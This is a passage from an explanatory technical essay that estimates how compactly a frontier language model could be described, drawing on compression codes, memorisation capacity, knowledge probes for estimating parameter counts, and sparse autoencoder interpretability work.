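Zᵢ is the i-th piece of data, Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final model. On a graph, the sum is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final value. The area is zero for pure noise, because the curve stays flat, and small for very simple data, because the loss drops at once. It is large only when the loss keeps falling over a long stretch of training.

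For language models, the loss falls roughly as L(D) = E + B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens so far. E is the loss that remains however much data the model gets, while B and β describe how fast the rest disappears. E cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

∫₀ᴰ B/u^β du − D × B/D^β = B·D^(1−β)/(1−β) − B·D^(1−β) = B·D^(1−β) × β/(1−β)

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known constants in 2022 with their model Chinchilla. In the version that Finzi and colleagues use, β is 0.285 and B works out at 411. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted data from the same experiments and got β = 0.3658 and B = 2,085. The constants give the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For Kimi K2, with D = 15.5 × 10¹², the calculation is as follows.

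| Step | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss above E at the end of training, B/D^β | 0.0716 nats | 0.0312 nats |
| Multiplied by β/(1−β) | 0.0286 nats | 0.0180 nats |
| Multiplied by D | 4.4 × 10¹¹ nats | 2.8 × 10¹¹ nats |
| In bits | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.0 × 10¹¹ |
| In gigabytes | 80 | 50 |

The estimate is 50 to 80 gigabytes, or roughly half a bit per parameter. Small changes in the constants affect it considerably. For example, rounding β from 0.285 to 0.28 raises the first result to 90 gigabytes. With the Chinchilla constants, the entire area under the curve, for data and model together, is about 5 terabytes. That is much smaller than 34 terabytes but still larger than the weights, and the subtraction removes over 98% of it.

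If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens per parameter as Kimi K2 (about 43 trillion in all), the same arithmetic gives 97 to 167 gigabytes, which is 6% to 11% of the 1.56-terabyte download.

The shortest program equivalent to the model could be longer or shorter than any of these figures. Nobody has a program as short as the figures suggest, which is what it would take to make them upper limits. Finzi and colleagues warn that the subtraction is not rigorous. The prequential code gives an upper limit on the shortest description of the data and model together, and the finished model's code gives an upper limit on the shortest description of the data once the model is known. The difference between two upper limits can be too high or too low. A better method might also describe the same model in far fewer bits.

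The formula's constants come from models that were much smaller than Kimi K2, had no experts, and trained on different text with a different vocabulary. They describe the loss at the end of complete training runs, but the area depends on the loss at every point within one run. The calculation also omits the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, and assumes that no text repeats. The formula gives an infinite loss at the start of training, but that part of the curve adds only about a megabyte.

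### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues use this kind of estimate to measure what they call epiplexity, the amount of structure that someone with limited computing time can find in data. For a source of data X and a time limit T, they consider all programs P that can generate such data, and calculate its probability, within the limit. Among these programs they take the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

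The length of this program, |P|, is the epiplexity of the data. The second term is its time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable. A page of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every outcome the same probability. The same is true of the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. A simple repeating pattern has little entropy and little epiplexity.

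Epiplexity's time limit excludes programs that nobody could run, but epiplexity measures the length of the best program for a dataset, which need not behave like any particular model. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks and estimate the length of each from its training run. With networks of up to 160 million parameters, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games, then small greyscale images. The images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random.

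For larger datasets, they use the area formula. As the computing budget grows, the estimated epiplexity approaches B·D^(1−β) × β/(1−β), where D is now the number of tokens in the dataset. More computing power alone therefore can't raise the estimate above this limit, but more data raises the limit. With the Chinchilla constants, each doubling of the data raises it by 64%.

### Requential coding

Requential coding, a method from Qiu and colleagues, replaces the rough subtraction with an actual code for a model. It works because a model trained on another random sample from the same source would usually be about as good, and describing some random sample takes fewer bits than describing a specific one.

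The method uses two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on real data, while the student trains only on text it generates. At each step, the student uses a pseudorandom generator with a known seed to produce a numbered series of candidate batches. The encoder compares the two models' probabilities for these batches and selects one, using a rule that makes the selected batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the compressed file records only its number. The decoder has the seed and an identical student, so it can regenerate the batch from its number and repeat the training step without the teacher.

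Each number costs about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. Suppose the data is a single coin flip. If both models give heads a probability of 1/2, the student's first candidate will do and the divergence is zero, whereas a prequential code would spend one bit on the result. If the teacher is certain of heads, the student needs two attempts on average to produce it, and the divergence is one bit. Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected length of the file is at most

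Σ [ KLₜ + 2 log₂(1 + KLₜ) + 5.21 ]

where KLₜ is the divergence for the batch at step t. With batches of a million tokens or more, the last two terms hardly matter, and the length is close to the cumulative divergence. To keep the divergence low, the researchers average the teacher's recent weights, which removes noise that the student would otherwise have to copy. They also periodically reset the teacher to the student's weights and retrain it until it recovers its earlier loss.

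In the experiments with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, requential coding used roughly 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The complete codes took less than 4 bits per parameter. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, the codes took about 1 bit per parameter, and less as the models grew. When Qiu and colleagues held the loss fixed and increased the number of parameters a hundredfold, the total code length fell, because larger models learn more from each token.

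At one bit per parameter, Kimi K2 would take 125 gigabytes and Kimi K3 would take 350 gigabytes. The true figures may be much lower. The area formula, a prequential estimate, gives about half a bit per parameter for Kimi K2, and Finzi and colleagues found that such estimates are typically several times as large as requential codes. But nobody has measured a requential code for a model close to this size.

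Requential coding gives a second justification for the area formula. Finzi and colleagues show that if the teacher stays the same throughout and closely matches the real data, the cumulative divergence is approximately the area above the final loss. With the finished Kimi K2 as the teacher, the code for a new student with the same architecture would take roughly 50 to 80 gigabytes if the student learned from Kimi K2's text at the rate that the scaling law predicts for human text.

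The resulting program would be exactly equivalent to the student but only approximately equivalent to Kimi K2, and the error would be the remaining divergence between the two. Producing the file would also be impractical. The encoder must try about 2^KL candidates for each batch, so a divergence of just 100 bits would require about 10³⁰ candidates. Dividing batches into smaller blocks makes encoding faster but the file longer. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate the length without producing a file, by sampling text directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. They prove that a code of about this length exists, which is enough for a ceiling. The ceiling is probably not tight, because the file keeps growing throughout training even if the student later forgets some of what it has learned.

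### What prequential regret bounds

Prequential regret is the difference in length between the prequential code and the finished model's code for the same data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, under a certain condition, the average regret is at least as large as the average description length of the trained parameters. The theorem uses an unusual definition of description length, so it doesn't supply the missing proof for the area formula.

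Yang and colleagues consider classifiers, for which sender and receiver share the inputs, such as images, and only the labels are unknown. If training involves no chance, the theorem states that

average regret ≥ average of log₂ 1/T(θ | inputs)

Here θ stands for the trained parameters, and T(θ | inputs) is the probability that the algorithm produces exactly these parameters when the inputs are fixed and the labels vary according to their true probabilities. The description length is therefore the length of the network's codeword in a codebook of all the networks that this algorithm could produce from these inputs, with shorter codewords for more likely networks. If training involves chance, the theorem counts only the information that the parameters contain about the labels.

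A receiver would need the inputs, the training algorithm and the true probabilities of all possible labels to use the codebook, and none of these count towards the length. If the images completely determined their labels, the algorithm could produce only one network, and describing it would take zero bits however complicated it was. The theorem therefore gives no upper bound on the size of a stand-alone program.

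The condition is that the probability the trained network gives to its training labels is at least as high as the probability that these were the labels, given that training ended with this network. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when a network fits its labels almost perfectly but many other sets of labels would have led to the same parameters. It fails if the network fits poorly, or if it has memorised so much that the labels can practically be identified from its parameters.

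They could not check the condition directly, so they tested whether regret predicts how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92. This is good evidence that regret can warn of overfitting, but the experiment did not measure description length. In a second experiment, with 99 networks and 100 classes of images, three networks that had barely learned their training data had negative regret. A length cannot be negative, so regret cannot be an upper limit on description length for those three networks.

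Language models are unlikely to meet the condition. On average, it requires the loss on the training data to be below the true entropy of that data by at least the amount of information the parameters contain about the data. A model that trains on each text only once predicts that text about as well as it predicts new text, and no model's average loss on new text can be below the entropy.

### AlphaZero and the cost of unpacking

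AlphaZero's chess network is an extreme case of a short training recipe, because it learned from games against itself and needed no outside data. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. Together with the short learning program and a random seed, they are in principle enough to reproduce the network's tens of millions of parameters, but doing so takes thousands of hours on Google's specialised AI chips.

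People wrote much of the text that language models learn from, and nobody knows a short program that would generate it. But if another model wrote part of the training data, a recipe can replace that part with the model's weights, the prompts and the seed, which are enough to regenerate it. This saves space only if the text takes up more space than the other model.

Finzi and colleagues observed a trade-off between size and computing time in a small experiment with a cellular automaton. The automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. They trained networks to predict the row after 64 updates. Networks that predicted the final row directly had to learn how recurring patterns move and collide, and their estimated epiplexity rose with the computing budget. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote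 out intermediate rows achieved a shorter total description, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped. These networks had probably learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. For natural data, the researchers expect larger budgets to reveal more structure rather than a sudden simplification, at least until budgets become extraordinarily large.

Rebuilding Kimi K2 from the shorter description would also take a lot of computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, compared with two for running the finished model, so repeating the training would take as much computation as running Kimi K2 on more than 46 trillion tokens. It would produce the usual weight file, so running the model would need as much memory as before.

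The short description also wouldn't help anyone understand the model. A requential file is a list of batch numbers, and each number refers to text that only the student in its exact state at that step would generate. Changing one number would alter the rest of the training, so no part of the file corresponds to a particular fact or skill. To find out why the model gives one answer rather than another, someone would have to unpack the file and study the weights.

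## Facts that must be stored and skills that compress

A weight file gives an upper limit on the size of an equivalent program. To set a lower limit, we need to identify information that every such program must contain, and facts are the best candidate. A program can multiply two numbers without storing the answer, but it cannot calculate the year Hunan Normal University was founded, so to answer 1938 it must contain that year in some form.

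*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store. A year between 1500 and 2025 is one of roughly 500 possibilities, and log₂ 500 ≈ 9. A billion founding years that cannot be predicted from one another would therefore take up about 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes, in any program that gives them all correctly. Each question includes the institution's name, so the program needs no list of names unless it must also recognise invented ones.

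A year takes slightly fewer bits to store if some years are known to be more likely than others. Suppose that half of all institutions date from 1951 to 2025 and half from 1500 to 1950, with every year equally likely within each period. One bit identifies the period, and the year takes another log₂ 75 = 6.2 bits for the later period or log₂ 451 = 8.8 bits for the earlier one, for an average of 8.5 bits in total. Real facts may have other regularities that nobody has noticed, so the floor depends on the assumption that the facts are unpredictable.

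### Bits per parameter

A neural network needs more than 9 bits of storage for a 9-bit fact, because training doesn't use parameters as efficiently as a computer uses a disk. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of GPT-2-style models by training them on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. Each sequence had 64 tokens, chosen with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits a code based on the model's probabilities would need for the same sequence. The model has stored the difference. For example, if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, the code needs 64 bits and the model has stored the other 640.

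Researchers trained models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps each, on datasets of different sizes. As the datasets grew, the number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached its limit at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. Models trained with 16-bit numbers stored an average of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter at their limit. Using 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits in each number stored no data.

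In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested language models on facts stated in English sentences. They invented up to 20 million people and generated short biographies from sentence templates. Each person had one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. These choices come to log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) = 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but this adds no bits because the employer determines it.

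Allen-Zhu and Li used how well each model reproduced the facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and designs when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. It was about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. The models could use the facts to answer questions, so they had not just memorised sentences.

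Song and Ye (2026) report a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. Their two-layer models received four tokens and had to produce one randomly assigned label.

Training length explains part of the difference between such figures. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a model with 2.2 million parameters on random tokens and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, the 6.86-million-parameter model would train about 57,000 times on a dataset just large enough to fill it, while each fact in the biographies appeared 1,000 times. The biographies may also be harder to store, because a model must connect each fact to a name in many different wordings, while a random sequence always has the same order.

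Capacity also depends on where the parameters are. Tan and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the MLP blocks and 2.03 when attached to the attention blocks. A larger adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter when attached to an untrained model, whose final scores were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. Multiplying all the scores by one trainable number raised the figure to 3.23.

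Two features of Song and Ye's design could have lowered their result. Their MLP blocks had an extra gating step, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that this step made training harder and reduced capacity by a factor of 1.3 when facts appeared only 100 times. Many of their networks were also wide and shallow. In the one-layer models that Morris and colleagues tested, capacity fell from 3.9 to 2.9 bits per parameter as the vectors grew from 32 to 256 entries. Neither effect is large enough to explain 0.785 on its own.

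Multiplying each figure by Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters gives the following amounts.

| Experiment | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a model the size of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 3.6 | 1,260 GB |
| Biographies, 1,000 appearances | 2 | 700 GB |
| Biographies, mixture of 32 experts | 1.5 | 540 GB |
| Biographies, 100 appearances | 1 | 350 GB |
| Random labels | 0.785 | 275 GB |
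| Biographies, rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 245 GB |

The mixture-of-experts figure is probably the most relevant biography result, because Kimi K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. The model in that experiment used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token but stored almost as much as an ordinary model of the same total size. The last row is probably too low for Kimi K3, because its training included the four-bit rounding and could compensate for it.

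### When capacity becomes a floor

None of these amounts is a lower limit on the size of a program equivalent to Kimi K3. Capacity is the most that training can store in a model, so it is a lower limit only if the model is full and an equivalent program would have to reproduce everything in it. The random-token models meet this condition if the program must give the same probabilities for the memorised sequences. Such a program for the 6.86-million-parameter model almost certainly needs about 25 million bits.

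Song and Ye's other experiments show that a floor can be far below capacity. They trained networks on division modulo a prime number, a form of arithmetic in which every answer is a whole number below that prime. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 problems. Storing an arbitrary label for each would take 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. But a 30-character (240-bit) Python expression, `lambda a,b:a*pow(b,-1,113)%113`, gives all the correct answers, including those outside the training set. Some networks slightly too small to store the labels solved nearly all the problems, so training must have found a more compact solution than a table.

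Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages and found that, as the dataset grew, the models stored more details of individual passages until they reached their capacity. With still larger datasets, they stored fewer such details and predicted new text better. Frontier models train on far more text than they could memorise, so much of their capacity probably holds patterns that apply to many passages. Nobody knows how short a program for these patterns could be, but the requential codes for models trained on text already use only about 1 bit per parameter, well below the 3.6 bits per parameter that models can store when trained on random tokens.

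The amount of information a model stores also depends on how it is trained. Tan and colleagues used two methods to train the same adapter to add three-digit numbers. One used the correct answers, and the other, a form of reinforcement learning, used only whether the model's own attempts were right. Both reached the same accuracy, but the adapter stored about three times as much information about the particular examples when it was trained on the answers. An equivalent program that only has to match that accuracy could leave out the extra information.

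Other text in the training data also takes up capacity that could hold useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts worthless text, the model's capacity for biographical facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each fact still appeared 100 times. At the resulting 0.05 bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 would hold only 17.5 gigabytes of such facts. Putting a special marker before each biography, like a website's name at the top of a page, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

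Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain about 20 billion words and fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes. The estimate rests on a guess that each word carries less than one bit of knowledge. If it is right, storing every fact in these books and articles would put the floor at no more than 0.1% of Kimi K3's download. Facts from other languages, websites and computer code would raise the floor, but it's hard to see how facts alone could fill most of the file, since Kimi K3 could hold 620 billion founding years at 2 bits per parameter.

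### Estimating size from obscure questions

Li uses the capacity argument to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret. If facts take up parameters, larger models should be able to answer more questions about obscure facts.

The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the country that contains Tadekho Hill. GPT-5 wrote many of the easy questions, and most of the others come from the public database Wikidata and from records of computer scientists' publications. Li used six models of increasing size to assign the levels. A question is at level 3, for example, if a model with 32 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 7.6 billion did not. Level 7 consists of questions that all six got wrong.

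After removing 89 questions, nearly all of them ambiguous, Li compared the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The best-fitting line is

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and the line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. To test the method, Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from a line fitted to the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three. The 90% error band is a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

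Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well outside the range of Li's calibration, in which the largest model is DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3 overtook V4 Pro as the largest open model when Moonshot AI announced it in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026). Extending the calibration line to 2.8 trillion parameters predicts a score of 79% for Kimi K3, with an error band from 71% to 87%.

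For models with experts, the total number of parameters explains 67% of the variation in scores, while the number active for each token explains 41%. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that rarely used experts still store facts. But the contrast is weaker than it looks because the active counts cover a narrow range, as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) argue in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. In the first version of Li's study, the typical error in predicting a model's size was only 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

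The revised version, from mid-2026, includes these estimates for closed models.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 5.3 trillion | 1.7–17.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5 Pro | 77.0% | 2.1 trillion | 0.7–6.7 trillion |
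| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

Even these wide bands understate the uncertainty. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. It subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised any negative total for a level to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This helped small models, which often guess wrongly on hard questions, and so flattened the line, making a high score correspond to a larger size. Sturb and LawrenceC removed this adjustment and 131 doubtful questions, and estimated 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5, though they don't consider that number reliable either. Li conceded that "no single point estimate is honest" and dropped the penalty for wrong answers in the revision, which brought the estimate to 4.7 trillion.

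Refusals are another source of error, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that hasn't stored the fact. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models. Scoring that heavily penalises wrong answers favours cautious models, and it raises the estimate for version 4.7 to 1.5 trillion.

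The test is also weak evidence of the size of an equivalent program. Correct answers to all 1,311 remaining questions, at about 9 bits each, take up about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. The estimates in the trillions come from a comparison with other networks, and a better-designed program might store the same facts in far fewer bits.

A random sample of questions from a complete list would give a more useful lower bound on what a model stores. If a model gave the right founding year for 60% of a random sample from a list of ten million institutions, it would presumably store about six million of the years, or 54 million bits. Li's questions are not a random sample, because earlier models' answers determined the questions' levels.

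### Recall, skill and the densing law

On many tests, small models now match much larger ones from a few years ago. In 2024 Xiao and colleagues proposed a "densing law" for this trend (summarised by Sturb and LawrenceC). A model's density is the number of parameters that a model from a reference family would need to get the same score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Li uses a later figure of 3.5 months, which implies an elevenfold increase each year.

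If this applied to facts, newer models would score higher than older ones of the same size. In a sample of 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, a tenfold increase in size added 14.9 points, so a doubling added 4.5. A doubling of density every 3.5 months should have raised scores by 1.3 points a month at a fixed size. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size.

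Sturb and LawrenceC tested this result on the first version's data with many changes to the method, and it held every time. They point out that the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li's result shows a limit of the law but doesn't refute it. They also doubt the law itself, partly because its reference models were tiny and partly because developers now use more computation to train small models. That longer training could raise the models' scores without any new way of fitting skills into fewer parameters.

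The flat trend in recall also doesn't prove that models already store facts as compactly as possible. Developers may see little value in teaching models more about obscure villages. The trend also concerns parameters, not bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding parameters to 8 bits did not reduce the number of stored facts, so each fact takes half the file space it would at 16 bits. If training with four-bit rounding also preserves recall, the file could shrink by half again.

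### A small engine with a large database

These results suggest that a frontier model might be a small engine containing its skills and a large database of facts. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, procedures such as reasoning, and language. Better training can reduce the number of parameters needed for procedures and language, but each independent fact still takes up space. Li has not measured the size of each group.

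There is some evidence for this picture, since more reasoning apparently cannot replace missing facts. Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering raised scores on Li's test by an average of only 2.3 points, and not at all on the hardest questions. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which do more computation for each answer, mostly scored about one point higher than the standard versions.

Models also seem to learn facts separately, like entries in a database. For the most prominent places and institutions in Li's test, the models gave the correct name 73% of the time but the correct founding year only 47% of the time. Text that mentions a famous bridge nearly always includes its name but seldom its opening year. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, adapters on MLP blocks stored more than adapters on attention blocks. About 98% of Kimi K3's parameters are in its experts, which serve as its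 MLP blocks.

Engineers have built language models with a separate store of facts. DeepMind's RETRO, from 2022, searches a database of two trillion tokens for passages similar to the current text and uses them to predict what comes next. With 7.5 billion parameters, it predicted test text about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the database counts toward the program's size, and at 17 bits per token it takes up more than 4 terabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for GPT-3's parameters at 16 bits each. RETRO is therefore larger in total despite having far fewer parameters, because its database contains whole texts, including unnecessary wording.

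A database of bare facts could be much smaller. Suppose the densing law held for two more years, so that an engine with 24 billion parameters could match Kimi K3's skills. At Kimi K3's 4.5 bits per parameter, this engine would take 13.6 gigabytes. A database ten times as large as Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks would add 17.5 gigabytes. The total of 31 gigabytes is 2% of the size of Kimi K3's download. Nobody has built such a program, and the calculation relies on a disputed trend and a guess about how much knowledge there is to store.

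### Where facts and skills overlap

It is hard to say what would belong in the engine and what in the database. Li counts vocabulary as part of language, but no rule determines that "kestrel" means a small falcon. A better algorithm cannot supply the tens of thousands of such arbitrary connections that a translator knows, or the many links between symptoms and diseases that a doctor knows.

Many facts, however, are partly predictable. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the employer determines the city, and a country's capital is more likely to be a large city than a village. Li deliberately removed questions whose answers a model could calculate or easily guess. The test therefore covers facts that are unusually hard to compress, and its results may not apply to the rest of a model's knowledge.

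One network can also memorise a task that another solves with a general rule. In Song and Ye's division experiments, small networks learned the rule without first memorising the training problems, even when they had enough capacity to memorise them. Larger networks often memorised the problems first and learned the rule later. The number of parameters used for facts would therefore differ between these networks, and would change within the same large network during training.

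Recall can depend on computation. Reasoning helped little on average in Li's test, but it raised the score of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 17 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 15. These models evidently had some facts in their parameters that they did not recall when asked directly. Removing the facts from such a model would require finding both the facts and the computations that retrieve them.

Finally, a program that combines an engine with a database of true facts would not reproduce a model's mistakes. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both answered an obscure question in Li's test incorrectly, they gave the same answer 56% of the time. For pairs of models from different companies, the median rate of identical wrong answers was zero. Invented answers therefore depend on the particular model.

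## Thirty-four million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A weight file does not label which numbers concern London or Python, so even someone who suspects that a model is a small engine with a large database cannot look up either part in the file. Interpretability researchers have instead tried to recover a vocabulary of concepts from the model's activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used training to produce a list of 34 million concepts for a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic had released two months earlier.

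### More features than dimensions

In microgpt, each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every block reads and adds to. In a large model this vector has thousands of entries, and an entry rarely means anything on its own. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, called a feature, in the space of these vectors. For example, the vector for a word in a travel guide might be the sum of a long vector in the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, a shorter one in the direction for tourism, and several more for the grammar of the sentence.

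A vector with 8,192 entries has room for only 8,192 directions at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent features as directions that are almost at right angles, which leaves room for many more features.

For example, suppose three features are represented in a plane by arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the vector with the feature's arrow and replace negative results with zero. If only one feature is active, the dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the reading is correct. If two are active, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so we can still tell which two. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features if few are active at the same time.

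There is far more room in more dimensions. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√8,192 = 0.011, positive or negative. If 300 random features are active at strength 1, they change the reading of any other feature by about √300 × 0.011 = 0.19. If 12 million were active, the change would be about 38, and the readings would be useless.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

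Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a set of them, called a dictionary, from millions or billions of activation vectors. For each vector x, its first half calculates the strength fᵢ of every feature, and its second half adds up the directions of the active features to give a reconstruction x̂:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

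The dictionary entry for feature i consists of a direction dᵢ and a second list of numbers, wᵢ, for detecting it. The offsets cᵢ and b are also learned. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the average of the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes the network to use few features at a time. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5 because low losses at that setting tended to go with interpretable features, but they had little confidence that it was the best choice.

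The researchers also choose the number of features before training starts, so the 34 million in the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment was a setting rather than a result.

### One layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues recorded the residual stream halfway through the model and trained three dictionaries on it, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

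Many features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features. This test cannot distinguish a feature that is never active from a very rare one, because a feature active once in a billion tokens has only a 1% chance of appearing in the sample.

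Many of the live features have a recognisable meaning. One is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and also on pictures of it, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature is active on errors in Python, C and Scheme code but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. The features also don't simply duplicate individual neurons (the intermediate numbers in the MLP blocks). For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

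Even the largest dictionary had obvious gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in the model, and they had no estimate of the total.

### GPT-4 and the dictionaries since

At about the same time, researchers at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens and a layer five sixths of the way through the model. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their design, called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on active features. They also added a training term that trains dead features to reduce the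 remaining error. Only 7% of the features were dead at the end of training, compared with up to 90% in versions without such measures. GPT-4's dictionary therefore has about 15 million live features, more than Claude 3 Sonnet's, although it is about half the size.

Gao and colleagues then tested the dictionary by replacing GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions and running the rest of the model as usual. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute as GPT-4. On an older measure, which uses setting the activations to zero as the baseline, the reconstructions recover 98.2% of the loss. Almost any substitute would score well on that measure, because setting a whole layer's activations to zero severely damages the model.

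More features would reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. The curve that best fits the experiments levels off with about 9% of the variance unexplained, however much computing power is used to train the dictionary. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the remainder may be noise or structure that a sum of directions cannot capture. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more features for the same accuracy when the number of active features is fixed.

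The large public releases of 2025 and 2026 cover more layers, with fewer features in each. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on every layer of five Google models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most of the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and the largest, on four layers of each model, have a million. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer. The closest relative of Kimi K3 with a dictionary is Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a dictionary on one of its layers. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire's paper, reports 3 billion tokens of training data and 33 terabytes of recorded activations, but not the number of features.

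Recent dictionaries still leave a good deal unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists 12 dictionaries for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, which miss between 12% and 29% of the variance. These figures slightly understate the unexplained share, because a few huge activations can dominate the variance. On ordinary content, the dictionaries miss 13% to 30%, and at layer 12 the share they miss is about a quarter higher than the overall figure.

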